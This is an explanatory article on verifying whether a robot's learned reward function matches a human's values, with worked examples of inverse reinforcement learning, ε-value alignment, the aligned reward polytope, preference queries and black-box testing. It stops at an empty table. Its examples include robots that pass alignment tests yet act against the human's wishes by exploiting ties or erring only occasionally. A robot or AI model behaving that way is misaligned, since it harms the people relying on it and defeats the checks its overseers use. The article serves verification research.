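# Testing whether a robot's learned objective matches a human's values

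## What does it mean for a robot's objective to match a human's?

Value alignment verification means checking whether a robot, or any other autonomous agent, pursues what a particular person wants from it. The problem arises in reward learning, where robots learn their objectives from people's demonstrations, comparisons and corrections instead of using a formula written by an engineer. A learned objective can be wrong in ways that stay hidden for a long time, so someone has to check it. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) formalizes this check and compares it to a "driver's test" that a human can give to any agent with as few questions as possible.

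*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives a household example of how a robot can learn the wrong objective. A person teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and her demonstrations pass a laptop sometimes at a good distance and sometimes close by. She cares about the laptop, but the robot sees only the varying distances, which would look the same if she didn't. From these demonstrations alone, it learns to keep the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. In the paper's statistical model, the probability of a demonstration depends, for each aspect of the task, on how much the person values that aspect multiplied by how consistently she attends to it while demonstrating. When the product is near zero, either factor could be the reason, and the robot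 cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone.

Here, a person's "values" are just a reward function for one task, a rule that gives each situation in the task a number. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses "human values" more broadly, for a community's social and moral norms, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes values that are many, compete with one another, and change with time and context. A reward function for carrying coffee captures very little of this. Abbeel and Ng noted the gap in a footnote about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004): a driver is perhaps really maximising "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but very hard to write as a function of the states of the road. So a robot can be perfectly aligned in the technical sense and still serve a bad purpose, such as pouring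 coffee on a colleague's laptop because its owner wants it there.

### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP):

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, R, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states, here the possible arrangements of the cup and the things on the table. $A$ is the set of actions, here the movements the robot's arm can make, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$.

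A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state $s$ is the discounted reward that the robot collects on average if it starts there and follows the rule:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right].$$

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state.

Abbeel and Ng, and much of the later work on verification, assume that the reward is linear, with $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The features $\phi(s)$ are measured properties of the state, and the weights $w$ set how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Everything relevant about a policy therefore fits into one short list of numbers, $\mu(\pi)$.

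In a very small version of the coffee task, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot makes only one decision, choosing a route at the start. The first feature is 1 when the cup arrives, which ends the task, and the second is 1 when the cup is above the laptop. The short route passes over the laptop at step 1 and arrives at step 2, so its discounted feature totals are $(0.81,\ 0.9)$. The detour avoids the laptop and arrives at step 3, with totals $(0.729,\ 0)$. If the owner's weights are $(10, -5)$, the short route is worth $8.1 - 4.5 = 3.6$ to her and the detour is worth 7.29, so she prefers the detour.

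The robot does not know her weights. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. In the basic form that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied, the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal and the learner looks for a reward function that makes it so:

$$\text{find } R \text{ such that } V^{\pi_E}_R(s) \ge V^{\pi}_R(s) \text{ for every policy } \pi \text{ and every state } s.$$

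Real demonstrators are less consistent, and the owner in the example let the distance to the laptop vary. Suppose the robot learns the weights $(10, 0)$. Under these weights, the short route is worth 8.1 and the detour 7.29, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop.

### Why comparing the numbers fails

The distance between the robot's weight vector and the owner's is not a reliable test of whether their objectives match. A robot with weights $(100, -50)$ is about 100 units away from the owner's $(10, -5)$, yet it behaves exactly as she wishes, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number and leaves their order unchanged. A robot with weights $(10, -0.5)$ is only 4.5 units away, but it takes the short route, which is worth 7.65 to it, instead of the detour she wants. With weights $(10, -1)$, the value of the short route drops to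 7.2, just below that of the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

Under the all-zero reward, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. This reward therefore satisfies the IRL condition above for any demonstrations, but a robot that adopted it would have no reason to prefer the detour. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They proposed a heuristic that picks, from this set, a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

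Two reward functions can also differ by more than scale and still lead to the same behavior. In potential shaping, a designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states that end the task, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. (Rewards here attach to moves instead of states.) If the first position on the detour has a potential of 10 and every other state has zero, the robot collects an extra 9 for entering that position and loses 10 for leaving it one step later, which after discounting is also 9. The two cancel, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.

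Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the complete family of such changes for a fixed environment. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a number $\Psi(s)$ for each state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

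with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. $\Psi$ plays the part of the best achievable value under $R_2$; the condition is that the best actions under $R_1$ attain it and all other actions fall short. Skalse and colleagues conclude that identifying the one true reward function is often unnecessary. If every candidate that fits the data leads to the same optimal policies, any of them will do for choosing a policy in that environment.

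### ε-value alignment and the rational robot

Brown and colleagues accordingly define alignment by what the robot's behaviour costs the human. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the highest value that any policy can reach from state $s$ under the human's reward function $R$. A robot with policy $\pi$ is ε-value aligned with the human in that environment if

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

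The left-hand side is the robot's regret, the value that the human loses because the robot follows $\pi$ instead of the best policy. Exact alignment is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. In the coffee task, the misaligned robot's regret at the start is $7.29 - 3.6 = 3.69$, so it counts as aligned for $\varepsilon = 4$ and misaligned for $\varepsilon = 3$. The definition does not use the robot's own reward function, which avoids the problem with rescaled robots. The human's scale still matters unless $\varepsilon = 0$. If the owner had written her weights as $(100, -50)$, the same spill risk would give a regret of 36.9, and a tolerance of 4 would be much stricter.

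To get from a robot's reward function to its behaviour, one needs an assumption about how it chooses. A rational robot always takes an action that is optimal under some reward function $R'$ of its own. For such robots exact alignment turns into a statement about two sets of policies:

$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R),$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ stands for the set of optimal policies. Whatever the robot might do as an optimal policy for itself has to be optimal for the human too. The inclusion runs one way only. If the owner has no preference between two safe routes and the robot always takes the left one, nothing is lost. If the robot is indifferent between two routes and she isn't, it may take the wrong one, and this is why the robot with the all-zero reward fails.

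With linear rewards, the condition can be checked with simple arithmetic. In the coffee task, a rational robot is certain to take the detour exactly when its laptop weight is below $-0.09$ times its delivery weight. Inequalities like this, one for each way the robot can go wrong, define a region of safe weights called the aligned reward polytope, which is the basis for the shortest tests. This depends heavily on the assumption that the robot is rational. A robot with excellent weights but a poor planner can still carry the coffee over the laptop, and inspecting its weights would not reveal that.

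### The smallest test that is reliable enough

A test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a misaligned robot that passes, and a false negative is an aligned robot that fails. Brown and colleagues pose verification as a search for the smallest test that keeps both within set limits:

$$\min_{T \subseteq \mathcal{T}} |T| \quad \text{such that, for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

$$\Pr(\pi \text{ passes } T) \le \delta_{\mathrm{fpr}} \ \text{ if } \pi \text{ is not ε-value aligned},$$

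$$\Pr(\pi \text{ fails } T) \le \delta_{\mathrm{fnr}} \ \text{ if } \pi \text{ is ε-value aligned}.$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all questions the tester could ask the robot, $|T|$ is the size of the chosen test, and $\Pi$ is the set of robot policies for which she designs it. Both limits are necessary because, without asking any questions, a test could avoid false negatives by passing every robot or avoid false positives by failing every robot. For the laptop's owner, a false positive is the worse error, so she would normally set $\delta_{\mathrm{fpr}}$ low and accept rejecting some good robots.

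The limit $\delta_{\mathrm{fpr}}$ caps the chance that a misaligned robot passes the test. The chance that a robot which has passed is misaligned is different, because it also depends on how many robots were misaligned to begin with. Suppose the test has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, exactly at its limits. If half of all robots are misaligned, about one in twenty of those that pass is misaligned. If nine in ten are misaligned, one in three of those that pass is.

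Verifying a reward function is easier than learning one. A learner trying to find the exact weight that the owner's reward function gives the laptop can keep refining its estimate indefinitely. A tester needs only a yes-or-no answer, and in the coffee task it can get one by asking a rational robot a single question about which route it takes from the start. Verification differs in the same way from cooperative IRL, where a human and a robot work on a task together while the robot learns the human's reward function.

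A policy's average return is a separate measure, and it has two weaknesses. A return of 3.6 means little unless one knows that 7.29 was possible, and an average can hide the cases that matter. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy whose feature totals lie within ε of the expert's. For weights of bounded size, this guarantees a value within ε of the expert's, even if the algorithm never recovers the right weights. But that value is an average over starting states. Suppose that the laptop is on the table one morning in a hundred, and that the robot always takes the short route, which is the right choice on the other ninety-nine. Its average regret is about 0.04, but its regret on the one bad morning is 3.69. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make the same point with two hypothetical driving models that both learn by imitating people. One fits human trajectories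 on wide, empty roads slightly better and handles rare hazards far worse, yet it can still get the higher average score. They propose checking many separate requirements, each with its own threshold, so that doing well on one cannot make up for failing another.

Brown and colleagues' definition deals with the problem by requiring low regret from every state. But under this definition, a robot can count as misaligned because of a state it would never reach in practice.

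### Explicit and implicit values

So far we have assumed that the owner can state her weights. Values are explicit when someone can write them down as a reward function, and implicit when they show only in choices or preferences. (*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) uses the same terms differently, to distinguish systems that represent values in a structured form from systems that pick them up as patterns in data.) The human's values and the robot's values can each be explicit or implicit, so there are four combinations.

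When the human's and the robot's objectives are both explicit, the tester has the human's reward function and can question the robot about its own or read it directly. Exact proofs are easiest in this idealised case. In other cases, only the human's objective is explicit. For example, a company with a precise scoring rule for deliveries may buy a machine with sealed software, so its engineers can only observe what the machine does. It is also possible for only the robot's objective to be explicit. A robot that learned by IRL has a list of weights that anyone with access can print out, but the owner who demonstrated the task has no such list to compare it with.

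In the realistic case, both the human's objective and the robot's are implicit. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Similarly, the laptop's owner knows that the cup went too close, but she could not say how many seconds of delay she would accept to keep it ten centimetres farther away. Many robots learn a policy directly and contain no separate reward function that a tester could inspect.

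Calling her values implicit assumes that her choices at least roughly follow a reward function that she cannot state. If her preferences shift with her mood or depend on something the features leave out, then $R$ in the definition of regret does not refer to anything definite, and "aligned within ε" has no clear meaning for her. If the assumption holds, she can still pick the better of two ways of carrying the cup when shown both, and a tester can use her answers to such preference queries.

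## How can a few questions prove that a robot's reward function is aligned?

*Value Alignment Verification* describes a test for when the tester knows both the human's reward weights and the robot's. The tester computes one list of linear inequalities from the human's reward function, and any robot whose weights satisfy all of them is exactly aligned. This takes less computation than finding each robot's regret, which requires solving the task again for every robot.

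The method assumes that the robot is rational, that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's, and that its answers come from the reward function it acts on. Rationality matters because it connects the robot's weights to everything the robot will do, including in states the tester never asks about.

### A choice between two routes

A robot starts in a cell with no features and has to reach a goal. The short route crosses one blue cell and the long route crosses two white cells. With a discount of 0.9, the short route reaches the blue cell at step 1 and the goal at step 2, so its discounted totals for white, blue and goal are $(0,\ 0.9,\ 0.81)$. The long route crosses white cells at steps 1 and 2 and arrives at step 3, with totals $(1.71,\ 0,\ 0.729)$. Subtracting the short route from the long one gives

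$$g = (1.71,\ -0.9,\ -0.081).$$

The product $g \cdot w$ is the extra value of the long route to anyone with weights $w$. The human's weights are $(-1, -50, 50)$, so the long route is worth $-1.71 + 45 - 4.05 = 39.24$ more to her. The vector $g$ depends only on the routes, so the tester can reuse it for every robot.

| | Weights (white, blue, goal) | $g \cdot w$ | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $(-1, -50, 50)$ | 39.24 | long |
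| Cautious robot | $(-2, -10, 20)$ | 3.96 | long |
| Hasty robot | $(-1, -2, 50)$ | −3.96 | short |
| Indifferent robot | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | either |

Only the cautious robot passes, although none of its weights equals the human's. The hasty robot has the same weights as the human for white cells and the goal, but its penalty for blue is too small. With its other two weights fixed, the penalty would have to exceed 6.4 for the long route to be worthwhile. Only the sign of $g \cdot w$ matters, because rescaling a reward doesn't change behaviour.

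### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

The general test starts from a result by Ng and Russell. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, called the policy's consistent reward set.

Take a policy $\pi$ that picks one action, $\pi(s)$, in each state. It is optimal exactly when the robot could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to $\pi$. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the robot does next, so it cancels, and only the values of the next states matter:

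$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, goes through this cancellation. The next step is to write the values in terms of the reward. If $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$ and $R$ is the column of state rewards, then $V^{\pi} = R + \gamma P_\pi V^{\pi}$, so $V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. With $P_a$ as the matrix for always taking action $a$, the condition becomes

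$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

This is a list of linear inequalities in the rewards. For rewards that are linear in features, let $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The inequalities are then

$$w \cdot \left(\mu^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) - \mu^{\pi}(s, b)\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } b.$$

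Each constraint restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and together the constraints form a cone with flat sides. In the two-route task, the cone has a single side, defined by $g \cdot w \ge 0$.

Suppose the human has only one optimal policy. An aligned robot can have no other optimal policy, so hers must be optimal under the robot's reward, and the robot's weights must lie in the consistent reward set. Membership doesn't guarantee alignment, however, because the set includes its boundary. The all-zero reward is always on the boundary, but less obvious rewards can be too. For a robot with weights $(-1, -6.4, 50)$, comparing the two routes gives $-1.71 + 5.76 - 4.05 = 0$. The human's policy and crossing the blue cell are both optimal for this robot, so it may do either.

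### The aligned reward polytope

*Value Alignment Verification* removes the boundary by making the inequalities strict. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the human, and let $A_R(s)$ be the set of all actions that are optimal for her in state $s$. The aligned reward polytope (ARP) contains the weights $w'$ that satisfy

$$w' \cdot \left(\mu^{\pi^*}(s,a) - \mu^{\pi^*}(s,b)\right) > 0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ in $A_R(s)$ and every action $b$ outside it. In words, the robot must place each action that is right for the human above each action that is wrong for her, on the supposition that it follows her policy from the next step on.

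To build the test, the tester solves the task once, for the human's reward. The feature totals then come from ordinary linear equations,

$$\mu^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu^{\pi^*}(s', \pi^*(s')),$$

which have the same form as the equations for a policy's value, with a list of features in place of a single reward. The tester writes the differences between right and wrong actions as the rows of a matrix $\Delta$. A robot passes if every entry of $\Delta w'$ is positive. That takes one matrix multiplication per robot, and the tester does not need to work out the robot's policy.

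The inequalities concern a robot that deviates from the human's policy for a single step, whereas a misaligned robot could follow an entirely different plan. Lemma 1 of the paper shows in four steps why the inequalities are still enough.

1. Take any $w'$ in the ARP, and let $R'$ be the corresponding reward. The inequalities mean that $Q^{\pi^*}_{R'}(s,a) > Q^{\pi^*}_{R'}(s,b)$ for every right action $a$ and wrong action $b$. Here $Q^{\pi^*}_{R'}(s,a)$ is the value, by the robot's reward, of taking $a$ once and then following the human's policy.
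2. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that no one-step deviation can improve is optimal. No deviation to a wrong action improves $\pi^*$ under $R'$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal for the robot as well as for the human.
3. Because $\pi^*$ is optimal under $R'$, the values in step 1 are also the values that the robot would get by behaving optimally after its first action. The strict inequalities therefore hold for the robot's own optimal values: $Q^*_{R'}(s,a) > Q^*_{R'}(s,b)$.
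4. A rational robot takes only actions with the highest $Q^*_{R'}$, so it never takes a wrong action in any state. A policy made up entirely of right actions is optimal for the human. Hence $\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)$, which is exact alignment.

The proof relies mainly on the policy improvement theorem, which turns a finite list of one-step comparisons into a conclusion about every plan the robot could make.

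### When the human has several best actions

Lemma 1 gives a sufficient condition for alignment, but some aligned robots do not meet it. Suppose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each worth 5 to the human and $b$ is worth 0. A robot that values $a_1$ at 3, $b$ at 2 and $a_2$ at 1 always takes $a_1$, so the human loses nothing. The robot still fails the test because it values $b$ above $a_2$, even though this error never changes which action it takes.

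A misaligned robot can also pass the test when there are ties, because step 2 of the proof has a gap. The inequalities rule out deviations from a right action to a wrong one, but they don't compare right actions with one another. The robot's reward may depend heavily on a difference between right actions that doesn't matter to the human.

Suppose a robot can go left and reach outcome $x$ after one step, or go right and then choose between $y_1$ and $y_2$, which arrive one step later. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The human values $x$ at 10 and both $y_1$ and $y_2$ at 1, so she wants the robot to go left. Her policy happens to pick $y_1$ at the second choice. The robot values $x$ at 10, $y_1$ at 1 and $y_2$ at 100. At the start, the test compares going left, which is worth 9 to the robot, with going right and then taking $y_1$, which is worth 0.81, so the robot passes.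 But it actually goes right and takes $y_2$, which is worth 81 to it and only 0.81 to the human.

Letting the human's policy choose between $y_1$ and $y_2$ at random does not help. A robot that values $y_1$ at −100 and $y_2$ at 15 passes because its average value for the right-hand branch is low. But it will go right anyway, because going right to $y_2$ is worth 12.15 to it and going left is worth only 9.

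The tester can close the gap by choosing one action in each state that is best for the human and also requiring the robot to value it at least as highly as the actions tied with it. Step 2 then holds, because no deviation can improve the chosen policy. However, the test then fails more robots that break ties differently but harmlessly.

This is often unnecessary. If tied actions always have the same feature totals, every linear reward ranks them equally, and the original proof still holds. The test then passes every aligned rational robot and fails every misaligned one. The simplest case is a state with a single best action. Another is two equally long paths over cells of the same colours, which covers many of the ties in gridworlds, the small grid maps researchers usually use to study these tests.

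### Removing inequalities that add nothing

A large task produces many inequalities, one for every pairing of a right action with a wrong one in every state, and most of them follow from the others. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A grid has two rows of three cells. The top middle cell is grey and the rest are white, including the top left cell, which is the exit. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The human wants the robot to leave by the shortest route that avoids the grey cell. From the top right corner, this means going down, left twice and up.

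Each of the five cells outside the exit has one right action and three wrong ones, which makes fifteen comparisons. Write $w_0$ for the weight of white and $w_1$ for the weight of grey. Twelve of the fifteen compare routes that differ only in how much time the robot spends on white cells, and they all reduce to $-w_0 \ge 0$. The remaining three are different:

- From the top right corner, going around must be at least as good as cutting across the grey cell: $2.539\,w_0 - w_1 \ge 0$. The coefficient is $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3$.
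- From the bottom middle cell, going left must be at least as good as going up into the grey cell: $w_0 - w_1 \ge 0$.
- From the grey cell, leaving must be at least as good as walking into the wall and staying there for another step: $0.1\,w_0 - w_1 \ge 0$.

The tester can use linear programming to find which of these inequalities are needed. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose variables must obey linear inequalities. To check one inequality, the tester removes it from the list and finds the smallest value its left-hand side can take while the weights obey the others. A limit on the size of the weights keeps this minimum finite. If the minimum is zero or more, the other inequalities already guarantee this one, so the tester deletes it permanently. If the minimum is negative, the tester keeps the inequality, because some unwanted weights would satisfy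 all the others.

In the small grid, the comparison from the bottom middle cell is redundant because

$$w_0 - w_1 = (2.539\,w_0 - w_1) + 1.539\,(-w_0),$$

and neither term on the right can be negative. The same reasoning removes the comparison from the grey cell. The inequality $2.539\,w_0 - w_1 \ge 0$ has to stay, because without it a robot with weights $(-1, -1)$ would satisfy the list and cut across the grey cell. So does $-w_0 \ge 0$, without which the list would admit a robot that likes white cells and never leaves. Two inequalities therefore do the work of fifteen. Made strict, they are the ARP for this grid.

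After the tester removes duplicates and rows of zeros, one pass through the list is enough. In the ARP test experiments, two rows counted as duplicates when the cosine distance between them was below 0.0001. This is a practical shortcut, but it could discard an inequality that a robot very close to the boundary violates.

Brown and Niekum measured the effect of pruning in the related task of choosing demonstrations that would teach a learner every inequality. On random 81-cell grids with eight features, their algorithm needed about 67 demonstrated actions on average when it kept the redundant inequalities and about 17 when it removed them. The resulting policies were almost equally good, with wrong actions in 0.6% and 0.7% of states, respectively.

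### What the tester can ask

Theorem 1 of *Value Alignment Verification* covers four kinds of question. The simplest is to ask for the robot's weights. One query returns all $k$ weights, and the tester multiplies them by $\Delta$. Few robots will provide their weights on request, but two of the other methods recover the same weights from less direct information.

If the robot can report its reward for individual states, the tester needs at most $k$ answers for $k$ features. Each answer is a linear equation, $R'(s) = w' \cdot \phi(s)$, and $k$ independent equations determine $k$ weights. In the two-route task, the robot's rewards for a white cell, the blue cell and the goal are its three weights. When one feature is always a combination of others, fewer answers are enough, because the tester can drop that feature without changing any prediction about the robot's behaviour. If the reports are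 noisy, linear regression can estimate the weights, but the proof is no longer exact, because a small error could change the sign of an entry of $\Delta w'$ close to zero.

Some robots store how good a situation is in the long run, and not the reward for the situation itself. The tester can then recover a reward by subtraction:

$$R'(s) = Q^*_{R'}(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{R'}(s').$$

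For the cautious robot, moving from the blue cell to the goal has a value of $-10 + 0.9 \times 20 = 8$, and the goal has a value of 20. From these two answers the tester computes $8 - 0.9 \times 20 = -10$, the robot's weight for blue. If an action can lead to at most $d$ different states, finding each reward takes at most $d + 1$ queries, one for the action and one for each possible next state. With $k$ features, the total is at most $k(d+1)$. A task with ten thousand states, five features and three possible outcomes per action therefore needs at most twenty queries. The tester has to know the transition probabilities, but the number of states does not affect this limit.

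Preference queries need the least access to the robot, since it only has to say which of two trajectories is better. If it prefers trajectory $\xi_B$ to $\xi_A$, its weights satisfy

$$w' \cdot \left(\mu(\xi_B) - \mu(\xi_A)\right) > 0,$$

where $\mu(\xi)$ stands for the discounted feature totals along the trajectory. The tester no longer learns the weights themselves. She learns that they lie in a region, and the proof goes through if the whole region lies inside the ARP. In the two-route task, one question is enough. A robot that prefers the long route to the short one has told the tester that $g \cdot w' > 0$, which is the entire ARP.

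In larger tasks where each action has only one possible outcome, the tester can build one question from each row of the pruned matrix $\Delta$. The question compares a trajectory that begins with the right action to one that begins with the wrong action, and both then follow the human's policy. This doesn't work when outcomes are uncertain, because each row then averages over many trajectories and a single pair usually won't match it. The tester can still ask about made-up trajectories, including ones no sensible robot would follow, and combine the answers.

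How many made-up questions would she need? *Value Alignment Verification* puts the number of random preference queries as logarithmic, relying on a result by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They consider the volume of weight vectors, of length at most 1, that remain possible after a series of random linear inequalities. To reduce this volume by $x$ per cent, their corollary requires

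$$n = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

inequalities. Seven are enough for 99%, and ten for 99.9%. Behind the formula is the idea that each inequality cuts the remaining volume in half.

This figure calls for caution because random questions do not keep halving the region: once the region is narrow, most questions miss it. With only two weights, $n$ questions with boundaries in random directions leave on average $1/(n+1)$ of the original region, so seven questions leave an eighth of it rather than a hundredth. Brown, Goo and Niekum also describe random inequalities on the true reward as infeasible to obtain in practice, and their own learning method instead uses trajectories with increasing amounts of added noise.

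More importantly, a small region can still lie partly outside the ARP. If $\Delta$ has twenty linearly independent rows, no seven answers can prove alignment, however much volume they remove. Seven inequalities leave directions in which the weights can change without limit and without affecting any answer, and at least one of these directions leads out of the ARP. An exact proof therefore needs at least as many questions as $\Delta$ has independent rows. The logarithmic figure does not depend on the number of features, so it cannot be the number of questions an exact proof needs in general.

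Brown and Niekum's teaching experiments show that relying on volume can end teaching too early. They tested an earlier algorithm that keeps adding demonstrations while these shrink its estimate of the remaining volume of possible reward weights. Even with ten million sample points for the estimate, it stopped after about eight demonstrated actions on average, and the learner then chose wrong actions in 19% of states. This was partly due to estimating volumes by sampling and partly due to ties between actions. When two actions in a state are equally good, demonstrating both forces an equation on the weights, which flattens the region of possible weights to zero volume even if most of the weights are still unknown.

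A tester who uses preferences can check whether she has asked enough questions. For each row of $\Delta$, she runs the linear program from the pruning step, using the inequalities from the robot's expected answers as the constraints. If those answers imply every row, passing the test proves alignment. If they don't, the program produces weights that would give all the right answers and still violate a row, and she can design the next question to exclude them.

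### Two questions about an island

*Value Alignment Verification* demonstrates the method most clearly in a gridworld adapted from a collection of safety test problems. A robot on an island has to walk to a green cell, where the task ends. The other cells are white for land and blue for water. The human's reward is 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue, so she wants the robot to reach the green cell by a short path that avoids water.

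After pruning, the test has two preference queries. In the first, the robot chooses between going to the green cell and visiting more white cells, which exposes a robot that would put off finishing. In the second, it chooses between crossing white cells and crossing blue ones. Any rational robot with a linear reward over the three colours is exactly aligned on this map if it gives the human's answer to both.

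Two inequalities might look like too few for three weights. They are enough because one combination of the weights has no effect on behaviour. Add 1 to the weights for white and blue, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the weight for green. A trajectory that reaches the green cell at step $T$ then gains

$$\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\right) + \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the same for every $T$. A trajectory that never arrives gains the same amount. Every plan becomes better by an equal margin, so their order does not change. (The two-route task has this property too: the change is $(1, 1, 10)$ when the discount is 0.9, and $g \cdot (1, 1, 10) = 0$.) What remains after setting this combination aside is a two-dimensional problem, and a cone in two dimensions is a wedge, with at most two sides. A much larger island would need no more questions than a small one,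 provided that its cells had the same three colours.

The paper's second example, a room with red lava in place of the water, has the same structure, and its test also needed only two questions. With a fourth colour, the wedge becomes a three-dimensional cone, which can have any number of sides. In the paper's random gridworlds, the number of inequalities grew with the number of features.

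## What can be tested when the robot shows only its actions?

A tester may not be able to see the weights, values or preferences of a robot with sealed software. Engineers call such a robot a black box. The tester can still put the robot in a state and watch what it does as often as she likes. She knows the human's reward function, so she can tell whether an action is right, but not why the robot chose it.

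*Value Alignment Verification* contains an impossibility result for this case, Proposition 1: no finite number of sampled actions can certify that a black-box policy is exactly aligned. The difficulty is that a policy may choose at random. If the robot takes a wrong action in some state with probability $p$, it passes $n$ checks in that state with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Exact alignment requires $p = 0$. For any number of checks $n$, a small enough nonzero $p$ brings the probability of passing them all, $(1-p)^n$, arbitrarily close to 1. A robot that errs 1% of the time passes ten checks with probability 0.904 and a hundred with probability 0.366. The tester needs 299 checks to catch it with 95% probability, and a robot that errs one time in ten thousand passes that many with probability 0.97.

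If the robot always did the same thing in the same state, one question per state would be enough to fully test it in any task with finitely many states. But the tester would have to assume this consistency, since no finite sample of the robot's actions can establish it.

Allowing a small regret makes the problem easier. In the six-cell grid from the previous section, the exit is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey and the other cells are white. If the human's weights are −1 for white and −10 for grey, going around the grey cell from the top right corner is worth −4.10 to her and cutting across it is worth −10.81. A robot that cuts across 1% of the time has a regret of 0.067 from that corner. With a tolerance of 0.5, this robot counts as aligned, and a robot exceeds the tolerance through this error only if it cuts across more than 7.4% of the time. Such a robot would cut across at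 least once in 39 trials from that corner with 95% probability.

That number is manageable for one cell, but it becomes 39,000 on a map with a thousand cells, and even more if small errors in several cells can add up to a large regret. *Value Alignment Verification* therefore considers three heuristics for choosing a few states in which to test the robot. None of them repeats tests, so a robot that errs only occasionally will usually pass all three.

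### States where a mistake is expensive

What a robot does matters much more in some states than in others. A car on an empty motorway can drift a little to either side without consequence, but a car behind one that brakes hard has to slow down at once. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing users how a robot acts in states like the second, which they called critical states.

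They gave two definitions. The first uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. A state is critical if the entropy of $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is below a threshold $t$, which means that the policy strongly favours a few actions. This only works if the policy is indifferent where indifference is harmless, and an ordinary optimal policy often isn't: it may pick one action with certainty everywhere, making every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with a method that rewards randomness as well as performance. The second definition uses the values of actions:

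$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q(s,a) > t.$$

The left-hand side is the loss from choosing the next action at random instead of choosing the best one. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable in practice, because a policy could meet the randomness requirement by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as limits that cut off extreme actions.

Huang and colleagues show the user the states that the robot treats as critical. She checks whether the robot does the wrong thing in any of them, whether any are harmless, and whether a state she considers critical is missing. Missing states are hard for people to notice. In an experiment with 72 participants and the video game Pong, they showed five groups hand-built sets of critical states, each with at most one error, and told a sixth group only that the policy wins in 95% of cases. A visibly wrong action lowered participants'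 trust, their willingness to deploy the policy and their belief that it could manage without help, compared with the error-free set. A missing critical state did not significantly lower any of these ratings. Almost half of the participants who saw an error-free set still said they would take control in a critical state, even though they had watched the policy act correctly in a similar one.

The verification test avoids the problem by using the human's values instead of the robot's to define critical states. The tester computes $Q$ from the human's reward function, lists every state where the loss exceeds $t$, and asks the robot for its action in each. She no longer has to notice which states are missing from the robot's list.

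On the six-cell grid, with a discount of 0.9, the losses are as follows.

| Cell | Right action | Loss from one random action |
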